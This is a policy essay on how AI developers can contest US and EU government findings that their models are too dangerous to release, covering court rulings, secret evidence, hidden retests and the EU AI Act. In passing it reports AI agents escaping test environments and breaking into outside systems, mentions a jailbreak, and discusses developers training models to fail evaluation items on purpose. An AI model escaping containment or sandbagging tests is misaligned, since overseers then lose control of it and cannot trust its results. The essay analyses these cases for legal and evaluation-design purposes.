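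The government would answer that it is regulating what a model can do, regardless of the content of its output. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that content-neutral permit systems don't need the full *Freedman* procedure, but do need adequate standards to guide officials and effective judicial review. An is-informed letter with no published criteria, issued under a statute that excludes APA review, would have trouble meeting even these lighter requirements. They apply, however, only if a model or its use counts as speech.

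### How far judges defer on technical questions

If the government blocked a release under a statute that allowed APA review, the developer could challenge the evidence itself, but judges would be reluctant to choose between two sets of experts. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science. A prediction that a new model will help attackers fits that description closely.

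In another 1983 case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, the government had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts. The Court set aside that decision because officials had not properly explained it. The Court said they had to examine the relevant data and explain how the facts supported their conclusion.

The two cases suggest which technical complaints could succeed. If CAISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt and explained why a real attacker could afford that, a judge would almost certainly not substitute 10 million. If the developer reported that the test machine contained the password and CAISI ignored the report, a court could well set the finding aside. A developer should put every objection in writing before the decision, since a court usually reviews the record the agency had when it decided.

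Courts also defer more to decisions grounded in expertise, so a ban that followed CAISI's advice would be easier to defend than one that political officials imposed against that advice. Hoefer distinguishes between controlling models that add to what attackers can already do and controlling any model with a sensitive capability. Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with rival models matters greatly under the first policy but hardly at all under the second. A judge would need to know which policy officials were following to decide whether they ignored relevant evidence, and the lack of a published standard makes that harder to establish.

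Judges defer less on legal questions. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told them to interpret statutes for themselves, without deferring to an agency's reading just because the wording is ambiguous. But the Court based that ruling on section 706 of the APA, one of the sections that export law excludes.

### Two rulings on the same thin evidence

Anthropic's lawsuits over its designation as a "supply-chain risk" are the best recent evidence of how judges treat a weak security case. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company under two procurement statutes after it refused to let the Department of War use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Neither designation was a finding about dangerous capabilities. On March 9, 2026, Anthropic challenged one in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit.

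In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. The memorandum relied mainly on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to its models after delivering them. The government later gave up that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left only officials' distrust of the company.

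Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but she compared its stated fear with its actions. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. Afterwards, his department kept negotiating with the company. On August 27, she ruled that the designation was arbitrary, that it was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and that the government should have heard the company first. Anthropic could have "readily dispelled" the misunderstanding about its technology, as quoted in Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

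The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1 on September 25. It held that the department "had ample support for its conclusion", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. The majority pointed to Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and to Anthropic's statement that a potential military operation would break its terms of use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority also thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

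The refusals seem to be the same episode Lin had dismissed. She noted that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic promptly worked to fix the problem.

The courts reached different results largely because the statutes differ. The statute in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. The one in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that it requires no hostile intent. Judge Karen Henderson dissented on that point. This suggests that the definition of danger in a future law on model releases could matter more than the quality of the tests. If officials need only show that a model could plausibly cause harm, a few successful test runs may be enough.

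Both courts were also reviewing the government's choices as a buyer. Lin stressed that the department was free to pick its AI vendor, and said only that it had gone much further. A ban on releasing a model to the public would restrict dealings between private parties, so a developer would have a better argument for close scrutiny. But the government would probably also have test results, which judges find harder to dismiss than a loss of trust.

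Some critics thought Lin had already been too strict. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that she gave too little weight to the military's uncertainty about a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product.

The final rulings took 171 and 200 days, so the early orders may matter more to a developer. Lin temporarily blocked the designation 17 days after Anthropic sued. The D.C. Circuit refused to do so in April. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A judge could similarly describe the harm from a blocked release as a limited financial risk to one company.

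On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on November 18. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those cases are some evidence that it will, though three is a small number.

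The ruling's treatment of procedure matters most to other developers. The department had skipped the notice and the chance to respond that the statute requires. The majority called this harmless because a response "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which takes the quotation from Anthropic's petition. If that reasoning stands, an agency that refuses to hear a developer can later argue that it would not have changed its mind. The developer would then have to show how its evidence might have changed the decision, possibly without having seen the government's evidence.

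## How can a developer answer evidence that is secret?

Governments keep evidence about a model secret for three main reasons: to protect intelligence sources, to withhold details that would help attackers, and to stop developers from training on the test. A "classified" marking doesn't show which reason applies. A developer should ask, because a remedy that works for one kind of secret may be useless for another.

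In the Fable 5 dispute, unnamed sources claimed that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the jailbreak. If officials learned this from an informant, showing Anthropic the original report could have exposed that person. Repeating a test would not have helped, because the claim was about what somebody had done. Anthropic would have needed a summary that left out the source, or someone with access to the report who could challenge it on the company's behalf.

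Attack details, such as a working exploit or a jailbreak prompt, are dangerous to publish but usually safe to show the developer, which has the model and could produce the same output itself. A confidentiality order should normally be enough to protect them. The main exception is an unfixed flaw in another company's software, which officials may want to share with only a few engineers until that company fixes it.

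The government has to keep test items secret from the developer in particular. A developer under review benefits from a low score, so it could train the model to fail the questions it has seen while leaving the underlying ability intact. The remedy is to retest the model on new items.

### What American courts have required

The leading case on withheld evidence concerns President Obama's decision in September 2012 to block Ralls Corporation's purchase of four companies that were developing wind farms in Oregon. He acted on the advice of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign takeovers for security risks. Ralls had met the committee, given a presentation and answered questions, but nobody had shown it the evidence.

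The D.C. Circuit (2014) held that this violated due process. Before the president acted, Ralls should have received notice, the unclassified evidence officials relied on, and a chance to rebut it. Talking to the committee was not enough because Ralls did not know which concerns to address. OpenAI's and Anthropic's talks with officials in 2026 had a similar weakness, at least at the start.

A lower court then ordered CFIUS to disclose the unclassified evidence, consider a written rebuttal and send the president a new recommendation (*Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*). Ralls received 3,487 pages in November 2014 (Mayer Brown, *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*, 2014). The government claimed executive privilege over parts of only two documents (Mondaq). Officials could therefore have disclosed a great deal from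 the start, but Ralls waited almost 26 months for it. The parties settled in 2015, so nobody found out whether the rebuttal would have changed the decision.

*Ralls* gives a developer no right to classified evidence. The benchmark and threshold under Executive Order 14409 are classified, so an agency could comply with the ruling and still withhold the entire test.

Courts have already faced this problem with terrorist designations. In 2008, the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran asked the State Department to take it off the US terrorist list, saying it had renounced violence. The department refused, and only then gave the group a heavily redacted 20-page summary of the evidence. It declassified more after the group sued, some of it on the day the group's opening brief was due. In *People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran v. United States Department of State* (2010), the D.C. Circuit ordered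 the department to let the group answer the unclassified evidence and then reconsider its refusal.

The department had argued that earlier disclosure would have made no difference because the core of its case was classified. The judges refused to assume this, since a convincing answer to the unclassified evidence might also have changed how the secretary of state viewed the rest. The same court's 2026 ruling against Anthropic is hard to reconcile with this reasoning, because it excused the lack of a hearing on the ground that a response would not have affected Hegseth's decision.

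The judges also told the secretary to identify the sources she found credible and the part of the legal definition that each piece of evidence supported. A developer could similarly ask which test runs the finding relies on and which criterion each one is meant to satisfy. But the group stayed on the list while the department reconsidered, and did not come off until September 2012.

The Ninth Circuit went further in a case about an Oregon charity whose assets the Treasury froze in 2004. The charity asked for reconsideration in 2005 and sued after getting no reply, according to Willamette Law Online's *Al Haramain Islamic v. U.S. Dept of Treasury* (2011). In *Al Haramain Islamic v. U.S. Dep't of Treasury*, the Ninth Circuit allowed the Treasury to rely on classified evidence but held that it had to take reasonable steps to limit the unfairness. It could have offered an unclassified summary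 or let a security-cleared lawyer read the file. The Treasury argued only that these steps would be too much work, not that either would endanger national security. The charity still lost on this point because the judges were confident that better access would not have changed the outcome.

Anthropic and OpenAI are based in San Francisco, where the Ninth Circuit's rule applies, so they have a reason to sue there rather than in Washington if the statute gives them the choice.

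The Ninth Circuit warned that without disclosure, "even simple factual errors may go uncorrected." The case of Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian academic, shows how long it can take to correct one. She sued in 2006 after police stopped her from boarding a flight in San Francisco. In 2014, a judge found that an FBI agent had mistakenly put her on the no-fly list by ticking the wrong boxes on a form.

### Why the TikTok courts left the secret evidence aside

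In 2024, Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company sold it. When TikTok sued, the government filed some of its evidence in classified form and gave the company a redacted version. Lawfare reported that the redactions removed entire paragraphs and often made it hard to tell what the hidden evidence was supposed to show.

In *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland* (2024), TikTok and the other challengers objected to the secret filings and suggested that the court appoint a special master, an outsider who helps judges with complicated facts. The D.C. Circuit accepted the classified documents into its files but upheld the law on the public record alone, which made the request for a special master moot.

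The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law "without reference to the classified evidence," as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Classified Evidence in the Tiktok Case* (2025). Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed this in a separate opinion in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), writing that secret evidence raises "obvious constitutional concerns." He suggested that Congress might consider how to give parties a fair chance to answer it. At the hearing, he said that US allies often let lawyers see such material, according to SAN's *Supreme Court justices express concern about 'secret evidence' in TikTok case*.

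A court can leave secret evidence aside only if the public evidence is enough to decide the case. In TikTok's case, the judges had a public record of the company's ownership, its data collection and years of negotiations. If the only evidence against a model is a classified test, a court that ignores the test has almost nothing left to review.

Courts have not settled whether the government could win on secret evidence. In the Mojahedin case, the D.C. Circuit said its earlier rulings under the terrorism statute had not decided whether officials may rely "critically" on such evidence, because the public evidence had always been enough. Judge Henderson, who later dissented in Anthropic's case, wrote separately that the court's precedents do allow officials to rely on classified material.

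### An unclassified summary

An unclassified summary lets the developer read an account of the evidence while the government keeps the originals. In a case about one charity, the Ninth Circuit pointed out that the Treasury had produced a three-page summary for another.

A model evaluation should be easier to summarise than an informant's report. Without revealing any test items, the assessor can disclose which version it tested, whether the safeguards were on, the tools and token budget, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the number of successes. With these facts, a developer could raise most objections about elicitation, scoring and sample size.

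A developer given only a summary cannot check it against the logs. The summary might state that the model "obtained administrator access" but omit that the password was in a file on the test machine, and nobody outside the government would know. The Ninth Circuit also accepted that the subject itself is sometimes secret, which can make a summary impossible.

### Cleared lawyers and engineers

A lawyer with a security clearance can read the original evidence under a court order that forbids showing it to the client. The Ninth Circuit thought this would often be safe. But it acknowledged that the government might have good reasons to withhold material even from a cleared lawyer, and cited an earlier case in which giving a few lawyers access had led to a leak of military secrets.

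Officials may also argue that nobody on the other side can see the secret evidence. In Ibrahim's case, the judge asked for arguments on whether her lawyers could see classified information. DHS's *Defendants' Response to the Court's Order Requesting Briefing* (2013) replied that once a judge accepts a claim of state secrets, the privilege is absolute and neither side can use the information in the case. This mainly hurts whichever side needs the information to win.

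Even with full access, a lawyer is unlikely to notice a fault in the logs of a simulated network attack, so the developer also needs an engineer with a security clearance. The executive branch decides who gets a clearance, and judges rarely interfere. The developer's choice of expert would therefore depend partly on the government, its opponent in the case.

A security clearance means that an engineer is trusted with national secrets, but it does little to stop her from going back to work and letting the test items she saw influence the next training run. To prevent this, a court could bar her from working on training or safeguards for a year or two. American judges sometimes impose a similar bar in patent cases, prohibiting lawyers who have read a rival's technical secrets from drafting patents in the same field.

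### A special advocate

In British closed proceedings, a court hears secret evidence without one of the parties or that party's own lawyers present. A security-cleared barrister, called a special advocate, reads the evidence and argues for the excluded party. Parliament created this role for immigration cases in 1997 and extended closed proceedings to civil cases more generally in 2013.

The advocate can talk freely with the excluded party before reading the secret file. Afterwards, she generally needs the court's permission to discuss the case with them, because her questions might reveal something secret. She would need that permission, for example, to ask the developer whether a strange log entry was normal.

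Control orders imposed severe restrictions on terrorism suspects in Britain. In *AF (No 3)* (2009), the House of Lords held that a suspect must be told enough about the allegations to give the special advocate effective instructions. If British judges applied the same rule to AI models, the developer would get at least an outline of the government's test. But special advocates complained in 2011 that they had no practical way to call evidence. That would severely limit them in a technical dispute unless the court also gave them an engineer with security clearance.

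The People's Mojahedin won its removal from the British terrorist list in 2008, before a commission that can appoint special advocates. The State Department refused a similar request a few months later. The two bodies applied different laws, so the comparison does not show that special advocates caused the different outcomes.

### Private inspection by a judge

A judge can also read the secret evidence alone, with only the government's lawyers to explain it, while the developer sees nothing.

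Examining secret evidence can show that it is missing or irrelevant. In a 1995 immigration case that the Ninth Circuit discussed in *Al Haramain*, the classified file contained information about an organisation to which the individuals nominally belonged, but nothing about what they had done themselves. In 2013, the UK Supreme Court held a closed hearing at the Treasury's request in a case brought by Iran's Bank Mellat, and concluded that the secret judgment it had read contained nothing that could have affected its reasoning.

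Judges are much less likely to notice when relevant evidence is wrong. A judge who read the logs of a successful attack would see that the model had taken over the network, but probably not that it had been given the password.

### A neutral technical expert

A neutral expert could examine all the evidence, including the test items and the machine that ran the test, and report to the decision-maker. The expert would be much more likely than a judge to find the password. Federal judges can already appoint their own experts. The developer could submit questions in advance and read the report with the secrets removed.

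Few people are qualified to review secret evidence about a frontier model as an expert, and many of them have worked for an AI company or a government testing body. The parties also can't easily check the expert's reasoning unless both have seen the evidence, so one person's mistake could decide the case. Appointing two experts who work separately would reduce this risk.

### A retest on new items

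With a hidden retest, a developer can check the government's result without seeing the original questions. For a set of chemistry questions, it could work like this:

1. The government commits in writing to a method and a pass mark. The method covers the model version, safeguards, tools, token budget, attempts per question and scoring rule. The pass mark might be that the model must answer fewer than 50 of 100 questions correctly. Both sides get this document, and neither can change it later.
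2. A neutral body draws 100 new questions from the same distribution, meaning the same mix of topics, formats and difficulty as the original test. It can check the difficulty by running a few older models on both sets. If they do noticeably worse on the new set, the new questions are too hard.
3. The neutral body runs the test on a sealed copy of the model, using computers that neither side controls. If the test ran on the developer's servers, the developer could record the questions.
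4. Both sides receive the scores at the same time, broken down by topic. The questions remain hidden.

A review that uses more questions is less likely to reach the wrong result. If a model passes by answering fewer than half the questions correctly, and its chance of success on each question is independent, then with 100 questions a model with a true success rate of 40% would wrongly fail about 3% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% would wrongly pass about 2% of the time. With 20 questions, those error rates rise to about 24% and 13%.

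The rules also have to limit how many times the developer can try again. On the 20-question test, the model with the 60% rate would have about a one-in-three chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The parties could agree to a single retest or pool the results of all attempts.

A retest on new questions can show that the first result was due to luck or a few odd questions. It can also reveal that a developer trained its model to fail the original questions, because the model would then do much better on the new ones. But a retest can't correct a flaw in the method. If the standard set-up leaves a password on every test machine, new machines will have the same flaw, so a neutral expert would need to inspect the set-up first.

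Large cyber ranges are harder to replace than chemistry questions. The Last Ones is a single network, and building dozens of equally difficult ones would be expensive. The neutral body could move the flaws and change the passwords in the existing network, but this would test only how well the model attacks variations of it.

The developer also has to send its model's weights to the neutral body, and it will do so only if that body's security is very good. A retest also cannot establish whether a score of 50 out of 100 is dangerous.

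### Public thresholds and secret methods

A government could avoid some of these disputes by publishing the threshold and classifying only its test methods. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) pointed to export controls, which have long set public limits on encryption key lengths and chip performance while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. She argued that officials should likewise publish the cyber capabilities that trigger a review, so that a developer can predict before it finishes training a model whether the model will be covered. Under her proposal, a developer that disagreed with a finding would get written reasons, with narrow redactions for national security, and could appeal to another government authority.

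The objection to publishing a threshold is that companies will design their products to fall just below it. After the United States restricted exports of advanced chips in 2022, Nvidia made a version of its A100 for China with a slower connection between chips, which put it below the published limit. The Commerce Department tightened the rules a year later. De Mooy herself warned that developers can get around thresholds based on training computation, such as by improving a model after training with methods that need little computing power.

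The seriousness of the objection depends on what the threshold measures. If a developer makes its model worse at breaking into networks to stay below a capability threshold, the threshold has worked as intended. The problem is when the score falls but the ability remains, and keeping test items hidden is a good defence against that. Officials could reasonably keep a threshold secret if publishing it would reveal which attacks their own networks cannot withstand, but that reason does not apply to every capability they test for.

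De Mooy's comparison with encryption is imperfect because a company can check the key length in its own product, whereas a model's score depends on the token budget, the tools and the scoring rule. A developer can learn little from a threshold of "completes a full network takeover in three of ten attempts" without knowing those conditions. The government would have to publish them along with the threshold, but it could still keep the test items secret.

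## What can a developer contest in the European Union?

The EU's AI Act does not require a developer to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model. The developer of a very capable model must notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce any serious risks. The Commission can then evaluate the model itself, and can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, began enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

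A developer's rights depend on which action the Commission is taking. They are strongest before it imposes a fine, even though an order to take a model off the market would often cost the developer more.

### Does the Act reach an unreleased model?

A developer could first argue that the Commission has no power over a model that is still being tested. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. This exemption became controversial after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests in 2026 and broke into other organisations' systems. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think the exemption puts testing out of the Commission's reach. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act, also say that current rules do not cover testing. But Commission spokesman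 Thomas Regnier told AFP that the Act applies "starting from the testing phase" if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market (*EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, The New Indian Express).

Regnier's answer doesn't obviously cover a model that showed a dangerous capability but stayed inside its test environment. The Commission could point out that the duty to notify can begin before release, which suggests lawmakers did not mean to exempt unreleased models completely. No EU court has settled the question.

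### Arguing against classification

The Act's stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 52, in the European Commission's current edition of the Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the criteria for systemic risk, or of learning that the model will meet them.

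When it notifies the Commission, the developer can argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The developer has to prove this, and the Commission will reject arguments that are not "sufficiently substantiated". Article 52 does not specify whether safeguards count as characteristics of the model, so a developer would be safer arguing that the model is less capable than its training suggests, and supporting this with test results.

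The Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the largest online platforms, contains a very similar exception. In 2023 the Commission accepted arguments under that exception for Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser, but rejected ByteDance's for TikTok. Companies can therefore succeed with such arguments, although these concerned market position rather than danger.

The European Commission can also designate a model that is below the computing threshold. The criteria it lists include capability evaluations, the number of users and access to tools. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, and again six months after any refusal. Each request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. Retraining the model would probably qualify, but discovering a fault in the original test might not, if the fault existed at the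 time of the decision. A developer with that complaint should consider going to court immediately.

The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can send an alert that may lead to a designation or an evaluation. Article 90 allows this if the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the systemic-risk criteria. The panel must describe the facts and give its reasons, but it doesn't have to consult the developer or send it a copy. The developer gets a chance to respond later, if the Commission decides to act.

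Classification requires a developer to test the model and manage its risks, but does not stop a release. The developer can therefore usually take its time contesting the classification.

### Questioning the evaluation

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check whether the developer is complying with the Act if the information already gathered is insufficient. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. A request for access to the model must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons. Before requesting access, the AI Office may talk to the developer about the developer's own tests and safeguards, but doesn't have to.

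The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the detailed rules. They entered into force on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can demand access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and can inspect and change the system while it runs. It can ask for all the access that the developer's own employees have, and more. A developer would find it hard to argue later that the assessors had seen only a limited version of its model, unless the developer had imposed the limits.

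The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record the test. This protects the test items but leaves the developer without its own record to check the result against.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. It must consider any ownership or management ties between an expert and a developer, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object in writing that an expert lacks the independence or expertise the Act requires. The Commission may remove the expert if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves this. That standard is demanding, and a developer that shows only that an expert recently consulted for a rival might not meet it.

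Neither the Act nor the implementing rules give the developer a right to comment on the test design, question the assessors or demand a retest. The developer can offer its own results, but the Commission decides whether to repeat any test.

### Orders to restrict or withdraw a model

Article 93 allows the Commission to request measures that reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". The Commission can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The article does not repeat the evidence requirement for these harsher measures, and requires only that any measure be "necessary and appropriate". A developer could argue that a recall needs at least as much evidence as a milder measure such as a new filter. It could also rely on proportionality, a general principle of EU law, to argue that a filter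 would be enough.

Although Article 93 calls these measures requests, the Commission can fine a developer that does not comply. These requests should therefore be open to challenge in court, unlike the informal American request over GPT-5.6.

The AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" before it requests a measure. If, during that dialogue, the developer offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Such a settlement resembles Anthropic's agreement with the Commerce Department over Fable 5, but it would end in a formal decision. The developer cannot insist on a dialogue, and a settlement leaves the technical finding unresolved.

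The main procedural rights come from Regulation 2019/1020 on product safety, which Article 94 of the AI Act extends to developers of general-purpose models. Under *Article 18 Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019), an authority must give the exact grounds for its decision and tell the company which remedies are available and the deadlines for using them. Before deciding, it must give the company at least 10 working days to respond. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

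Ten working days is enough time for a developer to point out that a test used an old checkpoint, but probably not enough to rerun a large evaluation, particularly if the developer has only just learned what the Commission tested.

The implementing rules also let the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. To do this, it needs an urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding that the developer broke the Act, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach. The developer can therefore contest whether the model is dangerous enough to justify urgency and whether the developer appears to have broken a rule. A company that had carefully tested a powerful model and put strong safeguards on it would have a decent argument on the second point.

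The developer could also argue that the power itself is unlawful. The Commission based its implementing rules on two provisions of the Act. One lets it set out arrangements for evaluations, and the other lets it set out safeguards for proceedings over fines. Stopping a release arguably goes beyond both. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model. It could also cite *Camera Care* (1980), in which the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, allowed it to order interim measures under a competition regulation that did not mention them. But the Court said that such measures must respect the company's basic procedural rights and be temporary, and the 2026 rules set no maximum length for an interim hold.

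### Seeing the file before a fine

A developer has the most procedural protection when the Commission wants to fine it. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and give it an opportunity to respond. Under Article 101, a fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's implementing rules set out how this works:

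- The developer has at least 21 days to reply in writing, and can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline.
- The reply can be up to 50 pages long. Annexes don't count towards the limit if they only contain evidence and are proportionate in length.
- The developer can ask to see the file, but only after it has received the preliminary findings. It gets every document that the findings mention, with confidential parts removed.
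- Named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the documents on the file without redactions. They may not share the contents with the developer.

The last rule handles confidential evidence well because it lets in people who could spot a faulty test. The experts cannot be the developer's employees when they get access. They may later join the developer or a competitor, but if they do so at any time until three years after the investigation ends, they must report it and confirm that they no longer have the documents.

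However, the right to see the file does not cover internal documents of the Commission or the scientific panel. The rules don't specify whether raw logs from an AI Office evaluation count as internal. If they do, the developer might get a report of the evaluation without the logs needed to check it. A developer could cite the Commission's 2005 notice on competition files, under which companies cannot see internal drafts but can see the results, terms of reference and methodology of commissioned studies.

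These rules on file access apply only to proceedings that may lead to a fine. A developer ordered to withdraw its model could still invoke the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gives everyone access to their own file, subject to confidentiality. But it would have to argue for the specific terms of that access, including whether outside experts can see the file. A company that disobeys an order may therefore get a better hearing than one that complies, as under US export law.

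### Review by the EU courts

A developer can ask the General Court, the lower of the two main EU courts, to annul a Commission decision. It generally has two months to file, plus ten days the court's rules add for distance. It can argue that the Commission lacked the power to act, broke an essential procedural rule, broke EU law in some other way or misused its powers. Either side can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

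A developer usually cannot bring a challenge until there is a decision that binds it. In *IBM v Commission* (1981), the Court of Justice refused to let IBM challenge a statement of objections, which sets out the Commission's case before a decision, because it was only a preparatory step. For the same reason, a developer probably could not challenge a panel alert or preliminary findings, but it should be able to challenge a designation or an order to withdraw a model.

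EU judges check a complex technical assessment for manifest error rather than repeating it themselves, but this review can be fairly searching. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), the Court of Justice said judges must check that the evidence is "factually accurate, reliable and consistent", that it includes everything relevant, and that it supports the conclusion. The Commission had banned a packaging company's takeover of a maker of bottling equipment, based on predictions about how the merged company would behave. The Court upheld the annulment of that ban.

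*Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002) is closer to a dispute about dangerous capabilities. The EU had banned an antibiotic in animal feed because it feared the drug would make human infections harder to treat, although its own scientific committee had found no immediate risk. The court upheld the ban. It ruled that officials could act before they were certain of the danger and could depart from the committee's advice, but that they needed scientific evidence and could not rely on a purely hypothetical risk.

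As in American courts, a developer would probably fail if it disputed the token budget. It would have a stronger case if the Commission had inferred a danger to the whole EU from the model's success on one undefended network without explaining the inference.

A court may also consider whether the assessors were competent. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), a German university wanted to import a Japanese electron microscope without paying duty, and the Commission refused on the advice of a group of experts. The Court of Justice held the refusal invalid, partly because the group lacked the necessary scientific knowledge and partly because the university had not had a chance to put its case. A developer could use this ruling against an evaluation of biological risk by people who know only software.

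Going to court does not suspend the Commission's decision. The president of the General Court can suspend it if the developer shows a plausible case and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm, and if the balance of interests favours suspension. Lost revenue is usually not enough, because a company can in principle recover money later. Pfizer failed to get the antibiotic ban suspended in 1999. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, also failed to get its designation under the Digital Markets Act suspended. It then lost its challenge to the designation, which took eight months, from November 2023 to July 2024, even under a fast-track procedure.

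### What merging companies get

The AI Act sets no deadline for finishing an evaluation, whereas EU merger control sets deadlines for the Commission's reviews. Companies must notify the Commission of large mergers and cannot complete them until it clears them. The Commission has 25 working days for a first review and normally 90 more for an in-depth one, with some extensions. If it misses the deadline, the merger counts as approved.

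Before blocking a merger, the Commission sends the companies a written statement of objections and lets them see its file. The companies can reply in writing and ask for an oral hearing, where they and their experts present their case to Commission staff and national authorities, who can ask questions. A hearing officer, who is independent of the team handling the case, runs the hearing, settles disputes over access to documents and reports on whether the Commission respected the companies' rights. The officer does not decide whether the merger is harmful. Witnesses do not testify under oath, so the procedure falls well short of a trial-type hearing.

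AI developers get some of these rights when they face a fine, and fewer when they face a restriction:

| Right | Blocked merger | Fine under the AI Act | Order to restrict a model | Urgent interim hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance to reply first | Yes | Yes, at least 21 days | Yes, at least 10 working days unless urgent | Possibly only afterwards |
| Detailed rules on file access | Yes | Yes | No | No |
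| Oral hearing | On request | Not provided for | Not provided for | Not provided for |
| Hearing officer | Yes | No | No | No |
| Court review | Yes | Yes, and the court can change the fine | Yes | Yes |

The lack of a hearing officer may matter more than the lack of an oral hearing. A hearing officer outside the AI Office's case team could decide quickly whether the developer's experts should see a test log. Under the AI rules, the Commission decides this itself, and a developer that disagrees may have to wait for the final decision before it can go to court.

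Merger law also shows why a developer should see the final version of a technical analysis. In 2013 the Commission blocked the delivery company UPS from buying its competitor TNT, partly because of a statistical model of prices. The Commission had discussed earlier versions of the model with UPS, but it never sent the company the final one, which it had settled on more than two months before its decision. The General Court annulled the decision in 2017, and the Court of Justice agreed in 2019. UPS only had to show that it might have defended itself better with the final version, not that the result would have been different.

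This right to be heard is a general principle of EU law, so a developer could rely on the UPS ruling if the AI Office changed a scoring rule or token budget after the developer had replied. The D.C. Circuit was much less generous to Anthropic, which had not received a hearing. UPS, however, won too late to save its deal, because FedEx had bought TNT in 2016. In 2022 the General Court rejected UPS's claim for about €1.7 billion in damages.

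### How the Commission has used its powers so far

The Commission has begun by using Article 91, which allows it to demand documents and information. Its first requests covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of released models. A second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq dates the requests to August 29, but Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives August 24. Mätzler's date is more likely to be right because his firm represents developers of such models and August 29 was a Saturday.

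OpenAI and Anthropic also received requests about their escaped agents. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, as Constantin reported, citing Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On September 11, Regnier had publicly mentioned recall as an option in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The Commission sent the two companies more questions on November 6. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and that formal investigations were possible (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

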